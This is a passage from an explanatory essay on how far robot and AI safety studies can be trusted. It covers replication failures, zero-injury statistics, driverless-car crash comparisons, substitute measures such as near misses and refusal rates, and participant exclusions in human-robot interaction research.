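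The project selected only positive results, so some decline was inevitable. Thirteen ways of judging success gave rates from 29% to 75%. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (2025) reports Fanelli's argument that talk of a crisis is unwarranted, because even a healthy field will produce some findings that don't replicate. That is reasonable for a science that can correct itself over decades, but a company needs to know sooner whether its safety feature works.

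None of those journals specialized in robots, and there is little evidence from HRI itself. *Crisis Ahead* describes the clearest case. Ullman and colleagues (2021) worried that one of their studies, with 42 participants, had been too small, so they repeated it with a different robot and 140 people, with the same robot and 200 people, and online with 396 people. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive, which readers of the first paper could not have known.

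Other failures are harder to interpret. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted to learn whether being watched by a robot changes how well people perform, as being watched by a human supposedly does. Psychologists call this social facilitation and have studied it since 1898. The team began with human observers. In the first experiment, 45 people matched shapes and answered questions about a story, either alone or with someone else in the room. In the second, 31 people did mental arithmetic for money while a fake software bug showed them the answers. They cheated in 24% of rounds with an observer and 22% without one. The team found no significant effect on performance or cheating in either experiment, so it never ran the robot conditions.

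Irfan and colleagues treat this as a warning against building on textbook psychology, and it is a useful one. But they also cite a review in which the average effect of social facilitation was below 0.2 standard deviations. Their first experiment would have had about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Their failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist, just as a small study of the software update would be weak evidence of safety. It does show that the effect was too small or unreliable for a robot study of similar size to build on.

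Some replications have succeeded. *A Three-Site Reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO Robot* (Strait, Lier and colleagues, 2020) tested an effect in which people who share a simple button-pressing task respond more slowly when a signal appears on their partner's side. With a humanoid robot as the partner, the effect appeared in Germany (47 participants), the US Midwest (51) and the Mexico-US border region (72). However, the study did not find that the effect grew when the robot seemed more like an agent, according to *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* (Gunes, Broz and colleagues, 2022).

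FORRT's *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports another successful replication. In 2025, Laban and colleagues repeated research on people confiding in robots with informal caregivers as the participants.

A handful of cases is too few to estimate the field's replication rate. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a workshop at IEEE RO-MAN 2024, described the size of the field's replicability problem as "yet unknown". Its organizers hope to measure it through a project called Many Robots, in which several laboratories would repeat the same studies with real robots and broader samples. At a second workshop at the 2025 conference, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, the organizers were still deciding which studies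 to repeat.

Progress has been slow partly because robot studies are difficult to replicate. Robots are expensive, many are one-off prototypes, and their software often isn't available. Gunes and colleagues cite a check of 800 papers from a 2017 robotics conference. Only 16 referred to source code that the checkers managed to build and run, and 15 of those needed extensive extra work.

Studies of people using AI software may be no more reliable, even though they should be easier to repeat. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) read hundreds of experiments on how people make decisions with AI and reports finding small samples, hardly any preregistration, and open data in fewer than 10% of papers. When Collins asked authors for their data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, and most never replied. This is one practitioner's impression,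 not a systematic count, but it fits what Bartlett and colleagues found in robotics. Collins doesn't expect a replication crisis in this field, because rebuilding someone else's custom software costs too much for most people to try. If that is right, a lack of failed replications is little evidence that the findings are sound.

### Larger experiments or more field studies

The obvious response to small samples is to call for larger studies. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, point out that an experiment with 15 people in each of two conditions has a power of only 0.26 for a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5), so it would miss a real effect of that size about three times out of four. They ask researchers to calculate the sample size in advance. Their example requires 64 people per condition, or fewer if everyone tries both conditions.

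In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, Fischer (2020) replies that this standard would almost rule out field studies. School classes have 20 to 30 children, many workplaces have fewer than 64 employees, and units in care homes are small. Researchers who need 128 people will therefore stay in the laboratory and recruit students and technology enthusiasts, who know that they are safe and have nothing to do except interact with the robot. Fischer also argues that many controlled findings would not replicate with other people, tasks or descriptions of the robot anyway, so statistical power is the wrong priority. The title refers to drug research, where a protein that blocks a virus in a dish is useless if it also kills the patient.

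Fischer is right that more students would not help much with the care-home claim, since the manager was asking about residents.

Evidence that context matters requires even more people. Suppose slowing the robot reduces dodging by 0.43 standard deviations in the laboratory and not at all in a care home. To detect this difference with 80% power, researchers would need about 680 people in total, roughly four times as many as they need to detect the laboratory effect alone. Small field studies don't have enough people to do this, and they can easily suggest differences that aren't there. If two identical studies each have 50% power, half of the time one will find a significant effect and the other won't. Researchers might then attribute a chance difference between two care homes to their different cultures.

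Psychology also offers evidence against context as a general explanation for failed replications. For the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated*, about 60 laboratories tested each finding. Findings that replicated did so in most samples, and those that failed did so with little variation between samples and settings. This evidence is less decisive for robots, because a study that 60 laboratories can run identically leaves out most of the differences between a student's laboratory visit and a resident's morning. For example, Gunes and colleagues describe an attention system that made a robot seem more socially present to adults who watched it online, but not to children who interacted with it.

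Both sides are open to compromise. Bartlett and colleagues accept that a study may have to be underpowered when its population is hard to recruit, such as people of advanced age. They ask researchers in that position to report the study's power and tone down their conclusions. They also object on ethical grounds that such a study takes up vulnerable people's time when it may not be able to answer its question.

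Researchers can also use a cheap study to decide whether an expensive one is feasible. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used online videos to estimate how much a robot's body language and speech affected people's perceptions of it. The results implied that a real-world study would need only 22 participants to compare a robot that used both with one that used neither, but 6,902 to compare body language with speech. A team that learned this in advance could drop the second comparison and spend its money on the first. Because these estimates come from videos, a careful team would recruit well over 22 participants in case the effect is smaller in person.

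The best way to test the assistant robot is probably to combine many small sites. Twenty care homes with ten willing residents each would provide 200 people, and each resident could spend some weeks with each version of the robot. Because residents of the same home share staff, corridors and routines, the group would provide less information than 200 unrelated people, and the analysis would have to allow for that. But the trial would be large enough to detect a moderate effect, and it would take place where the robot will be used.

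## Rare harms and the measures used in their place

A trial with 200 residents could show whether a slower robot makes people dodge less, because almost everyone who shares a corridor with a robot dodges it occasionally. Injuries are much rarer. If the robot is reasonably safe, it will probably injure nobody in the trial, and the team will have to interpret a count of zero.

### What zero injuries can rule out

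Suppose the robot injures someone in a fraction p of sessions, and that sessions are independent, so an injury in one doesn't make an injury in another more or less likely. The chance that a single session passes without injury is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier the team would have to be to see no injuries at all. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and look for the value of p that would give exactly that much luck:

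(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no injuries occur in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is the rate at which the chance of seeing no injuries is 5%. Any higher rate would make that result less likely. The limit is close to 3/n unless n is very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 paper written for surgeons, credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

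For the 24 students, the limit is about 12%. With 26 students it would be about 11%, so even a study of that size with no injuries is compatible with a robot that injures one user in nine. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions end in injury, a team needs about 30,000 sessions without an injury.

The care-home claim is about injuries per hour, so by the same reasoning, supporting it requires about 300,000 hours without an injury. The students provided 8 hours, which rules out only a robot that injures someone more often than once every 2 hours and 40 minutes. Fifty care homes that each ran the robot for ten hours a day would need about 20 months to collect enough hours, and the company would have sold the robots by then.

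A robot that meets the permitted injury rate can easily fail this test too. If its true rate is half the permitted rate, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 hours without an injury. The test could continue after one injury, but it would then require about 474,000 hours in total.

The upper limit is also not an estimate of the injury rate. The test with 24 students does not show that the robot injures 12% of its users, and engineers who know how weak its motors are have good reason to expect far fewer injuries. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend including such knowledge in the calculation as a "prior", a probability distribution for the injury rate before the test. They warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later decisions. For example, a care home that treated 12% as the robot's injury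 rate might keep an old hoist that injures 1% of users, even if the robot was much safer.

This is good advice for a manager who has to choose something, but the manufacturer will often supply the prior. After 8 hours of testing, a confident prior will almost entirely determine the answer. The manager should therefore ask what the test found and also what the engineers believed before it, and why.

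### Thirty sessions from the same person

Repeat sessions with the same people are rarely independent. One resident might steady herself on furniture, and so lean on the robot most days, while her neighbor never touches it. Thirty sessions with the neighbor would be unlikely to reveal that the robot tips over when someone leans on it.

A standard correction divides the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are. The value of ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than sessions from different people, and 1 if they are all the same.

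Suppose 1,000 users complete 30 sessions each without an injury, and the correlation between sessions by the same user, ρ, is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 30,000 sessions are equivalent to about 12,200 independent ones. The 95% upper limit on the injury rate rises from 1 in 10,000 sessions to about 1 in 4,100.

More sessions with the same users would help less and less. With ρ at 0.05, one user's sessions can't count for more than 1/ρ = 20 independent ones, so the 1,000 users can't provide more than 20,000. To reach its target of 1 in 10,000, the team would have to recruit more people, for a total of about 2,450 users at 30 sessions each.

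This correction is approximate because statisticians developed it for averages, not for runs of zero. A team that has seen no injuries can't estimate ρ for injuries from its own data, so it has to borrow a value from something more common, such as stumbles. Harms can also cluster by site and software as well as by user, since robots in one care home encounter the same rugs and door sills, and robots running the same software have the same bugs.

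### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how much evidence it takes to measure a rare harm directly. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the zero-event calculation to deaths on American roads. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

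Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car's safety before launch, at least for deaths and injuries. Proving safety takes far fewer miles for injuries than for deaths. At the reported rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, a little under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this approach treats mileage as the only evidence about a car. Engineers would take many precautions when developing one, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. But the message defends simple calculations as a check on optimism, because a claim that fails even when every mile counts as relevant evidence will certainly fail under realistic assumptions.

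Waymo, which runs the largest fleet of self-driving cars, has grown faster than some people expected. When it was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver, based on a target of 300 million miles. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. But the target applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Koopman pointed out that it also assumes software updates never introduce a new defect. Waymo considers its mileage too low for statistical conclusions about deaths.

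For less extreme harms, the evidence is now quite strong. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by Waymo's own researchers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues used federal crash reports and judged for themselves which crashes were serious enough to count. Waymo also updates its figures on its website.

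| Source | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Human crash rates for the same places, road types and vehicle types | Fewer injury crashes overall; 96% fewer at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas and years | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to police; 81% fewer injury crashes |
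| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Human crash rates, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

A fair comparison was difficult because companies had to report almost any contact, including a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' accounts of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They removed about a quarter as irrelevant and found that 22% of the rest definitely or possibly met this standard. The method is subjective, but they counted the uncertain cases against the driverless cars.

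Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes across several companies and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is persuasive evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes, although part of the reduction in injuries still comes from empty cars.

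Even 50 million miles of driving can produce too few crashes of one kind to show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found only three qualifying crashes with cyclists. Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so its cars might have been much safer around cyclists or much more dangerous. With over five times as many miles, Waymo now reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at human rates.

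The results also apply only to the places and conditions in the data. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and none of the comparisons includes freeways. Most of the figures combine many software versions. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a comparable rate.

The average human driver is not a very demanding standard either, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues state that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not make a deployment "safe".

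The assistant robot would start without the records that made these comparisons possible. No regulator has collected decades of data on how often human carers injure residents while handing them tea, and the manufacturer might not publish the robots' operating hours. If the care homes want a comparison, they will have to set up records of both before the robots arrive.

### Counting something more common

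Since researchers can't run a laboratory study for 300,000 hours, they measure something that happens more often. In robot studies, this may be how safe or comfortable people feel, how much they trust the robot, how far away they stand, how hard the robot pushes or how often it nearly hits someone. Studies of chatbots often use the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the system declines.

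These measures are reasonable, but they are evidence of safety only if they predict harm. Researchers would need to show that systems with better scores cause fewer injuries, and that changing a system to improve its score also reduces injuries. Giving a robot a friendlier voice, for instance, might raise its comfort ratings without reducing how often its arm hits people.

Near misses are a promising substitute because they often have the same causes as injuries. Suppose the team counts every time the arm passes within five centimetres of someone's head, and there is one injury for every 1,000 of these near misses. The permitted rate of one injury per 100,000 hours then corresponds to one near miss per 100 hours. The team could test this with 300 hours free of near misses, instead of 300,000 hours free of injuries.

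But the test supports the claim only if no more than one near miss in 1,000 causes an injury. If residents are injured in one near miss in 100 because they move more slowly than students, a robot that passes the test could still cause ten times as many injuries as the claim allows.

Crash reports suggest that the ratio of serious crashes to total incidents can vary a lot. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of the incidents involving Cruise, a rival driverless taxi company, to be possibly serious enough to involve the police, but only 18% of Waymo's. Using Waymo's ratio to predict Cruise's serious crashes from its total incidents would therefore have given about half the true number. The companies drove in different places and years, which may explain some of the difference. The share varied even more by type of incident. It was 72% when one vehicle hit the side of another and 7% when one was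 reversing.

To validate near misses as a substitute measure for injuries, the team would have to record both in many care homes and check whether the ratio between them stays about the same across homes, across kinds of near miss and after a software update. Some injuries would have to occur before the team could estimate the ratio, but it could then use the ratio to judge later versions much more quickly.

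A substitute measure that worked for an older technology may not work for a new one. When human drivers crash, the need for a tow usually indicates that the crash was fairly serious. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which only the other vehicle did, even though the automated car was usually stationary when hit. Fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Reversing crashes seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers when Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, but no serious reversing crashes remained once tows of the automated car were ignored.

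Refusal rates are less closely linked to harm than near misses are. Suppose the robot's language model declines 99% of a set of dangerous requests. A resident who can't remember whether she took her blood-pressure pill asks if she should take one now. Such an ordinary question would probably not appear in the set, but a wrong answer could put her in hospital. A model that refused every medical question would score well on refusals, but the resident might then guess.

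Researchers could test whether refusal rates predict harm by randomly assigning care homes to versions of the model that refuse more or less often, with a nurse checking the advice. They would compare medication errors between the groups. If the version with more refusals led to fewer errors, and the same happened with other models, refusal rates would be useful evidence about medication safety, but not about other harms, such as a resident becoming dependent on the robot for company.

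### Feeling safe and being safe

Perceived safety is easy to measure, and developers have good reason to care about it because a resident who is frightened of the robot won't use it. To show that perceived safety predicts injuries, researchers would collect ratings from residents in many care homes and then record injuries over the following year. They would also need to check whether design changes that raise the ratings reduce injuries.

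The relationship could easily be negative. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that many drivers put too much trust in partly automated cars, which need a human to watch the road constantly. For these drivers, feeling safer may mean paying less attention. Similarly, a resident who trusts the robot completely may not look up when its arm starts to move.

The questionnaires often have doubtful construct validity, and according to *Crisis Ahead*, a poorly validated scale may measure little except noise. *Crisis Ahead* cites a meta-analysis of robots at work in which some studies used homemade measures without reporting whether they were valid or reliable. Another meta-analysis, on children's trust in robots, criticized inconsistent and imprecise definitions of trust. A child who says "I trust the robot" might mean that it gives correct answers, that it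 keeps secrets or that it won't bump into anyone, and only the last meaning has much to do with collisions.

Even with better questions, people's answers can differ from their behavior, as in the meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch. Researchers should therefore also record where people stand and what they touch.

People also fail to report events that matter. US government estimates cited by Waymo suggest that drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, even though such crashes are hard to forget. In a care home, a night nurse may not write up a small bump, and a resident with dementia may not remember it by morning.

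Companies' written accounts can be misleading too. Jang used a language model to work out from operators' crash descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Jang attributes the errors to the way operators framed events, though the model may have misread some descriptions. The care homes would do better to install contact sensors on the robot and keep the raw logs than to rely on the manufacturer's summary.

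### Limits for force but not for distress

Contact force has the clearest link to injury of these measures, because researchers have studied how much force the body can take. ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification for industrial robots that work close to people, lists limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. These limits come largely from an experiment in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The limit for a steady force on the chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load.

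Force tests also avoid much of the problem with rare events. An engineer can drive the arm into a sensor thousands of times without involving a person, and can search for the worst case. If the motors can't exceed the force limit in any position, the arm is unlikely to crush someone's chest, and the team can learn this without waiting for an injury. The tests are much better evidence about that risk than a study in which none of the 24 students touched the arm.

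The limits are less reassuring for people in a care home. Pain usually begins well before injury in a healthy adult, which gives the limits a margin of safety, but this margin may be much smaller for someone with thin skin or brittle bones. The limits also cover only the contact itself, not a fall caused by a gentle push or a burn from hot tea the robot spills.

Psychological harms have no equivalent limits. Suppose residents talk to the robot every evening. One sleeps better, one becomes upset whenever a nurse takes it away to charge, and one stops going to dinner with the others. No agreed amount of attachment or withdrawal counts as an injury, and families might disagree about whether the second resident has been harmed. Doctors have depression questionnaires with cut-off scores, but these show only whether someone is probably depressed, not how much conversation with a robot is too much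 or whether the robot caused the depression.

A research team could still set its own limit in advance with residents and clinicians. It might decide that, over six months, the robot must not cause more than 2 extra residents in 100 to pass the cut-off for depression, compared with homes without one. If about a fifth of residents would pass the cut-off anyway, the team would need roughly 5,000 residents in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless robot meets this limit, even before correcting for residents who share a home.

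## Who takes part and who is left out

A trial with 5,000 residents in each group could still give the wrong answer if those residents were healthier than the ones who later use the robot.

### Who takes part in robot studies

Most participants in psychology research come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023) checked for the same bias in HRI research, using 827 studies from 749 papers at the field's main conference between 2006 and 2022. The limited information in those papers suggests that HRI samples are also mostly WEIRD.

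| Characteristic | Studies that reported it | What those studies show |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with computers or robots | 323 (39%) | 50 included people with a technical background, and 15 included people without one |
| Education | 270 (33%) | 239 had highly educated participants |
| Location | 259 (31%) | 203 of 272 locations were in Western countries, including 112 in the US |
| Disability | 150 (18%) | 69 gave no details |
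| Body, such as height or movement | 102 (12%) | Only 43 described it explicitly |
| Nationality | 74 (9%) | About 79% of participants with a stated nationality were Western |

Seaborn and colleagues point out that members of a group can take part in a study without anyone reporting it. Some participants in the other 677 studies were surely hard of hearing or unsteady on their feet, but a care-home manager usually can't tell whether a result applies to such people. Disability and body probably matter more for physical injury than anything else in the table.

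Many studies also exclude disabled people without a rule against them, because the tasks require participants to see a video or walk beside a robot, for example. Thirteen studies excluded people with certain disabilities on purpose. In 12 others, researchers were developing technology for disabled people but described their participants as healthy, able-bodied or typically developing.

Some studies do not report participants' ages. Baxter and colleagues' 87% figure for university samples leaves out 18 papers for this reason. Age also matters in research with children, because a robot that is safe around a ten-year-old may not be safe around a toddler. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Stower and colleagues, 2023) covered 325 studies from 2020 to 2022 and found that about 24% gave neither an average age nor an age range, and 28% did not report gender.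 *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) found that most papers in robot research on autism did not report gender either, and only 12 had a gender ratio similar to that of the autistic population.

Newer studies have similar participants. Helgert and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of virtual and augmented reality. Of the roughly 1,080 participants, 616 were university students and 42 were older adults. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which combined 146 studies of people with artificial and human partners, the average age was 29. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in artificial agents, included 16 studies with American participants, 15 with European participants and 12 with Asian participants. Researchers recruited participants for *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) with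 fliers on a university campus, and all 36 people in the final sample rated their experience with computers at 7 out of 7.

Students are sometimes the right people to test. *Teachy Mini* (2026) describes a teaching robot for universities, and its 24 participants were students and recent graduates. But they had to speak German well enough to talk to the robot. That requirement is sensible, though it leaves out foreign students with weaker German, whom the robot may be most likely to misunderstand.

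### From the notice board to the data

Suppose the manufacturer of the assistant robot tests it on care-home residents instead of students. It puts up a notice in the lounge, where residents who rarely leave their rooms never see it. The residents who sign up are probably more curious about robots and more confident on their feet than the rest. The research team then turns away anyone who is frail, has dementia or can't give consent. Over the next few weeks, some of the remaining residents stop coming because they dislike the robot, and the team analyzes the data from those who stay.

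In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested a robot intended for geriatric care that guides people as they walk. Their 24 participants were aged 68 to 88, a much better sample than students. But the team recruited from lists of people who had taken part in earlier research, and more than half of the participants had already met a robot. Participants also had to be healthy, not frail, and free of cognitive impairment.

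This probably affected the results. The force between person and robot peaked at about 20 newtons, roughly the weight of 2 kilograms. Leven and colleagues suggest that people treated the robot as a companion rather than a support, possibly because they could all walk without help. Some found it too slow. A frail resident might put far more weight on the robot's arm, and an engineer would need to know how much in order to stop the robot from tipping over.

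Researchers can recruit older people who are new to autonomous robots. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports a test with 18 people aged 74 to 90, 16 of whom had no experience with such robots. The test took place in an empty apartment in the participants' own retirement community. They all lived independently, though, so they differ from people who need a care home.

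### Losing the people most at risk

Recruitment notices and volunteering can bias a study in either direction, since keen volunteers might be unusually careful or unusually reckless. Screening and dropout are a more serious problem for safety claims, because researchers turn people away when the system might hurt them, and participants often leave because something has gone wrong.

*Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* excluded people with heart conditions. Studies meant for people with dementia often select the more capable ones. *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression* required good sight, hearing and mobility, and excluded anyone whose cognitive impairment prevented communication. *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia* studied nursing-home residents, but only those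 who could follow two-step instructions. Yet half of nursing-home residents have moderate to severe cognitive impairment (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025, *Robots in Nursing Homes*).

The effect of screening is easiest to see with mental-health chatbots. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) tested the chatbot Woebot on 160 adults for two weeks. About half used a version with generative AI, and nobody had a serious adverse event. But the study excluded people with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. The volunteers were also less likely to be concerned about the use of AI (20%, compared with 52% in a national poll).

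Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, kept such people in their study of another chatbot and had clinicians ready to call them. When they asked 624 users about the past two weeks, 13% reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. In a second group, limited to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5% did. Such thoughts are much more common than plans or attempts, so Campellone and colleagues would not have excluded everyone who had them. Still, a chatbot company should expect some of its users to be in serious danger, and the Woebot trial provides almost no evidence about them.

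Combining many trials doesn't solve the problem of who is left out. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis of chatbots for depression and anxiety, also excluded people at risk of suicide and those with psychotic disorders or severe cognitive impairment.

Dropout can hide harm even when a study recruits the right people. Suppose an assistant robot frightens 10 of 100 residents, and 8 of them withdraw in the first week. If nobody else leaves and the team questions only the residents who finish, it will find that the robot frightened 2 of 92, or about 2%, when it actually frightened 10%.

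Dropout rates in remote studies of digital health tools range from 30% to 70%, according to Glasner and colleagues. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, so many people left that the researchers recruited a second time to reach their planned sample size. Recruiting more people restores statistical power, but those who stay may be just as unrepresentative as before.

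Sometimes the harm is a reason for exclusion. Malinsky and colleagues plan to have a robot patrol three dementia units and look for residents who have fallen, and they will exclude residents who become agitated when the robot engages with them. That is humane, and it makes sense in a study of how well the robot detects falls. But if someone later cites the study as evidence that the robot doesn't upset people with dementia, the most important cases will be missing. A team can take the robot away from an agitated resident and still count the agitation.

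Researchers discard data after the session too. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) excluded 2 of 30 participants, partly because the system could not transcribe speech properly. *Meet My Sidekick!* excluded 9 of 45 because the robot failed or the participant filled in the survey wrongly. This is reasonable in research on how people perceive robots, but in a safety study, the sessions in which the robot broke down or misheard someone may be the most useful.

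Readers often can't check how much any of this matters. In the review by Spitale and colleagues, 46% of studies described no screening procedure, and none reported age and gender both before and after exclusions. Spitale and colleagues published a reporting checklist, but Romeo, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), who organized a workshop at the field's 2026 conference, write that researchers still lack easy access to standard guidelines.

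Excluding vulnerable people from studies is often the right decision. An ethics board should not let a team test an unproven chatbot on someone who is planning suicide unless clinicians are watching closely. But the safety claim then has to exclude the same people, and they should not be given the product. If a manufacturer excluded residents with dementia from its tests of a robot, a care home should not give them the robot until someone has tested it with them under supervision.

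### Adjusting for the wrong mix of people

If a study includes every important group but in the wrong proportions, the team can correct for this by reweighting. It measures the failure rate in each group separately, then averages these rates according to the groups' shares among real users:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here R is the expected rate in deployment, r₁ to rₖ are the rates in the k groups, and w₁ to wₖ are the groups' shares, which add up to 1.

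Suppose the assistant robot should stop when someone says "stop", but the command fails for 2% of students and 12% of people over 75, perhaps because older people speak more quietly. In a sample that is 95% students and 5% older people, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%. In a care home, 90% of users are over 75 and the other 10% are staff, for whom the command fails as often as it does for students. The same robot's failure rate there is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 2% = 11%, more than four times as high.

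The shares should reflect everyone who uses the command, not just residents. If staff say "stop" as often as residents do, each group's share is one half and the rate is 7%.

Reweighting also relies heavily on the groups with the fewest participants. With this mix, a study of 200 people has only 10 older people. If each of them says "stop" once, there is about a 28% chance that the command works for all 10. In that case, the team would estimate a failure rate of zero for older people and 0.2% for the care home. By the zero-event calculation used for injuries, 10 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

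If the study had no older people, reweighting would be impossible because the students' data would not give a failure rate for the 90% of users who are older.

A group can also be missing without anyone noticing. Suppose half of the older people have serious cognitive impairment, and the 12% is the average of a 20% rate for them and a 4% rate for the rest. A team that excludes people with serious cognitive impairment will measure 4% for older people and, after reweighting by age, predict a rate of 3.8% in the care home, where the true rate is 11%. Its report would still appear to cover the residents, because the team did test people over 75.

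The correction also fails if the team includes both groups but doesn't record who has an impairment. The team will correctly measure 12% for older people and predict 11% for any similar care home, but the rate would be about 18% in a dementia unit where every resident has a serious impairment. Unrecorded accents and dialects can cause the same problem, including in tests of AI agents without bodies. This is a practical reason to report participants' characteristics even if they seem irrelevant, since other people can't reweight results by ones that nobody recorded.

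### When a narrow sample is enough

Researchers who test students can reply that it shouldn't matter much who takes part if a result depends on something everyone shares. Seaborn and colleagues mention, as a possible example, that people tend to respond to humanlike machines as if they were human, often without realizing it, and that even those who know robots well may do so. When about 60 laboratories tested psychology findings, the results also varied little between samples.

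This reply is convincing for some safety claims. The time the robot takes to stop after someone presses its button doesn't depend on who pressed it. A bad result from a narrow sample can also be informative. If healthy 20-year-olds can't get out of the way of the arm in time, people in their eighties almost certainly can't either, so the team can slow the arm down without testing any residents first.

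The reply is much weaker when safety depends on hearing, balance, memory or clear speech, which vary a lot between people. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) concerns a healthcare robot that contradicts what a person remembers. Its 176 participants, whose average age was 41, watched a video online. Their responses can help show how a robot's explanations affect trust, but a resident who knows her memory is failing may be much less willing to argue when a robot tells her she has already taken her pill.

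A team that thinks a result applies to everyone can check this by testing a few of the people most likely to be exceptions. Suppose every student notices the robot's warning tone, but half of residents with hearing loss would miss it. If the team tests 10 of those residents, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will miss the tone.

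## Hidden operators and scripted confederates

A team could recruit the right residents and still learn little about its product, because a person may have helped control the robot in the study. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person (the wizard) controls all or part of a system that participants believe acts by itself. The name comes from the novel in which an ordinary man produces the wizard's effects from behind a screen.

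Researchers first used hidden operators to simulate machines that didn't work yet. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) describes an experiment from the early 1980s with a "listening typewriter". Participants dictated, a hidden typist typed what they said, and the system replaced any word outside a fixed dictionary with a row of Xs. The researchers wanted to find out how much imperfection people would put up with.

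### Behind the screen

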